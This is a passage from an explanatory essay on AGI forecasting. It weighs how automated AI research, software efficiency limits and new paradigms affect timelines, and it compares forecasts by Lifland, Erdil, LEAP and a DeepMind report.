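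| Increase in research labour | Successor needs very large experiments | Ordinary mix | Successor works on cheap hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 years | 6.2 years | 6.2 years |
| 10-fold | 3.9 years | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| 100-fold | 2.5 years | 6 months | 5 weeks |

If the next method resembles the transformer and shows its advantage mainly at large scale, it would still take years to arrive, even with a hundredfold increase in research labour. If it is the compact algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, AIs doing research could test huge numbers of candidates on ordinary GPUs, and the wait might almost disappear. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will do autonomous research, though, so he would not expect the hundredfold increase. Lifland mentions that companies with vast amounts of AI labour might turn to research that needs relatively little compute.

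The table assumes that AI systems can do everything human researchers can. If they can refine methods but not conceive new ones, every entry returns to about 6.2 years, less any time they save human researchers. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make it hard to believe that AI can't find new ideas at all. But they don't show whether it can recognise a promising idea that at first performs worse than the method it would replace. Anyone looking for a new paradigm has to do this, and benchmarks that reward the best score within 40 hours don't train that skill.

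### How much room is left

The loop also stops when software can't get much more efficient. The human brain gives some idea of how far away that limit is. By the rough estimate given earlier, the largest training runs of 2026 use around 4,000 times as much computation as a brain does in twenty years. A method that learned as well as people do could therefore cut computation by at least that factor, assuming those runs fall short of AGI. If efficiency triples each year, a gain of that size would take less than eight years, and researchers working ten times as effectively would achieve it in about nine months.

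AI could become more efficient than the brain, which has to run on very little power and can't copy what another brain has learned. In a 2025 model of a software-driven explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI had fully automated AI research. That range is wide mostly because so little is known about the limit on efficiency. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

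Past growth rates may also overstate how fast algorithms would improve in a software-only explosion. Such an explosion would take place at a nearly fixed scale of compute, where algorithms have improved only about half as fast, by Forethought's comparison.

Kokotajlo suspects that a later arrival of AGI would leave more room for a fast intelligence explosion, because companies would have far more compute by then and the first successful methods would probably use it inefficiently. If so, a long delay caused by the failure of LLMs could end very abruptly.

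### A new paradigm after AGI

The current approach might also reach AGI first and be replaced by something better afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses this as one of four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it describes as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are further scaling, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive improvement. Several could happen at once, and recursive improvement seems especially likely to lead to a new paradigm.

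Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They think progress under the current paradigm might reach its natural limits by 2030. They also think nobody can say at what point the obstacles to automated research will begin to matter. On that view, a new paradigm would mainly affect how soon superintelligence follows AGI.

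An intermediate case matters more for AGI timelines. SAR only has to be good at AI research, so LLMs could reach it while still being unable to learn a new job or run a household robot. If the automated researchers then found what was missing, the new paradigm would come after AI research was automated but before AGI. Among people who accept SAR in 2027, AGI forecasts depend heavily on how long the automated researchers would take to find it.

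### Why current forecasts differ by decades

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR: a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
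| LEAP, June 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters. Its June forecast predates the Navier–Stokes proof, the ARC-AGI-3 results and METR's report, so timing may explain some of the difference between it and the other forecasts. Lifland and his colleagues changed their forecasts substantially between August and November.

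Wording can make an even bigger difference. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the answers are 69 years apart, so the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project may not come entirely from a disagreement about technology.

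Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If such an explosion would also bring full automation, his median implies a 37.5% chance of full automation by 2040 in the remaining 80% of cases. Raising the chance of an early explosion to 50%, close to Kokotajlo's view, and changing nothing else would move the median from 2040 to the beginning of 2029. Disagreement about the feedback loop can therefore account for almost the entire gap between their medians, even though the chance of full automation by 2040 rises only from 50% to 69%.

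That disagreement is partly about whether AI will soon take over AI research, and partly about whether this would supply everything else that AGI requires. As Tadepalli points out, METR's report is evidence only about the first question. Two sceptics could both give a 21% chance of AGI by 2029 for different reasons. One might think there is a 28% chance that AI automates AI research by then and, if it does, a 75% chance that AGI follows in time. The other might put those chances at 70% and 30%. If AI does automate AI research by then, the first sceptic should raise their estimate to 75%, but the second only to 30%.

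Judging by his published reasons, Erdil is closer to the second. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, when he still expected AI to need about 30 years to do any job that people can do remotely, he argued that AI had progressed far faster in mathematics and programming than in acting competently over long periods. Evolution has refined such everyday abilities for a very long time, which may be why nearly everyone has them and why they are hard for AI. He noted that going from a medium-strength chess player to a world champion takes about a 100,000-fold improvement in compute and software, whereas people differ very little in abilities that evolution has optimised. Automating mathematics would remove one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks.

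He has since brought his forecast forward by about fifteen years. Someone who shares Erdil's reasons should care less about how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising than about whether automated researchers can improve abilities that have no good benchmark.
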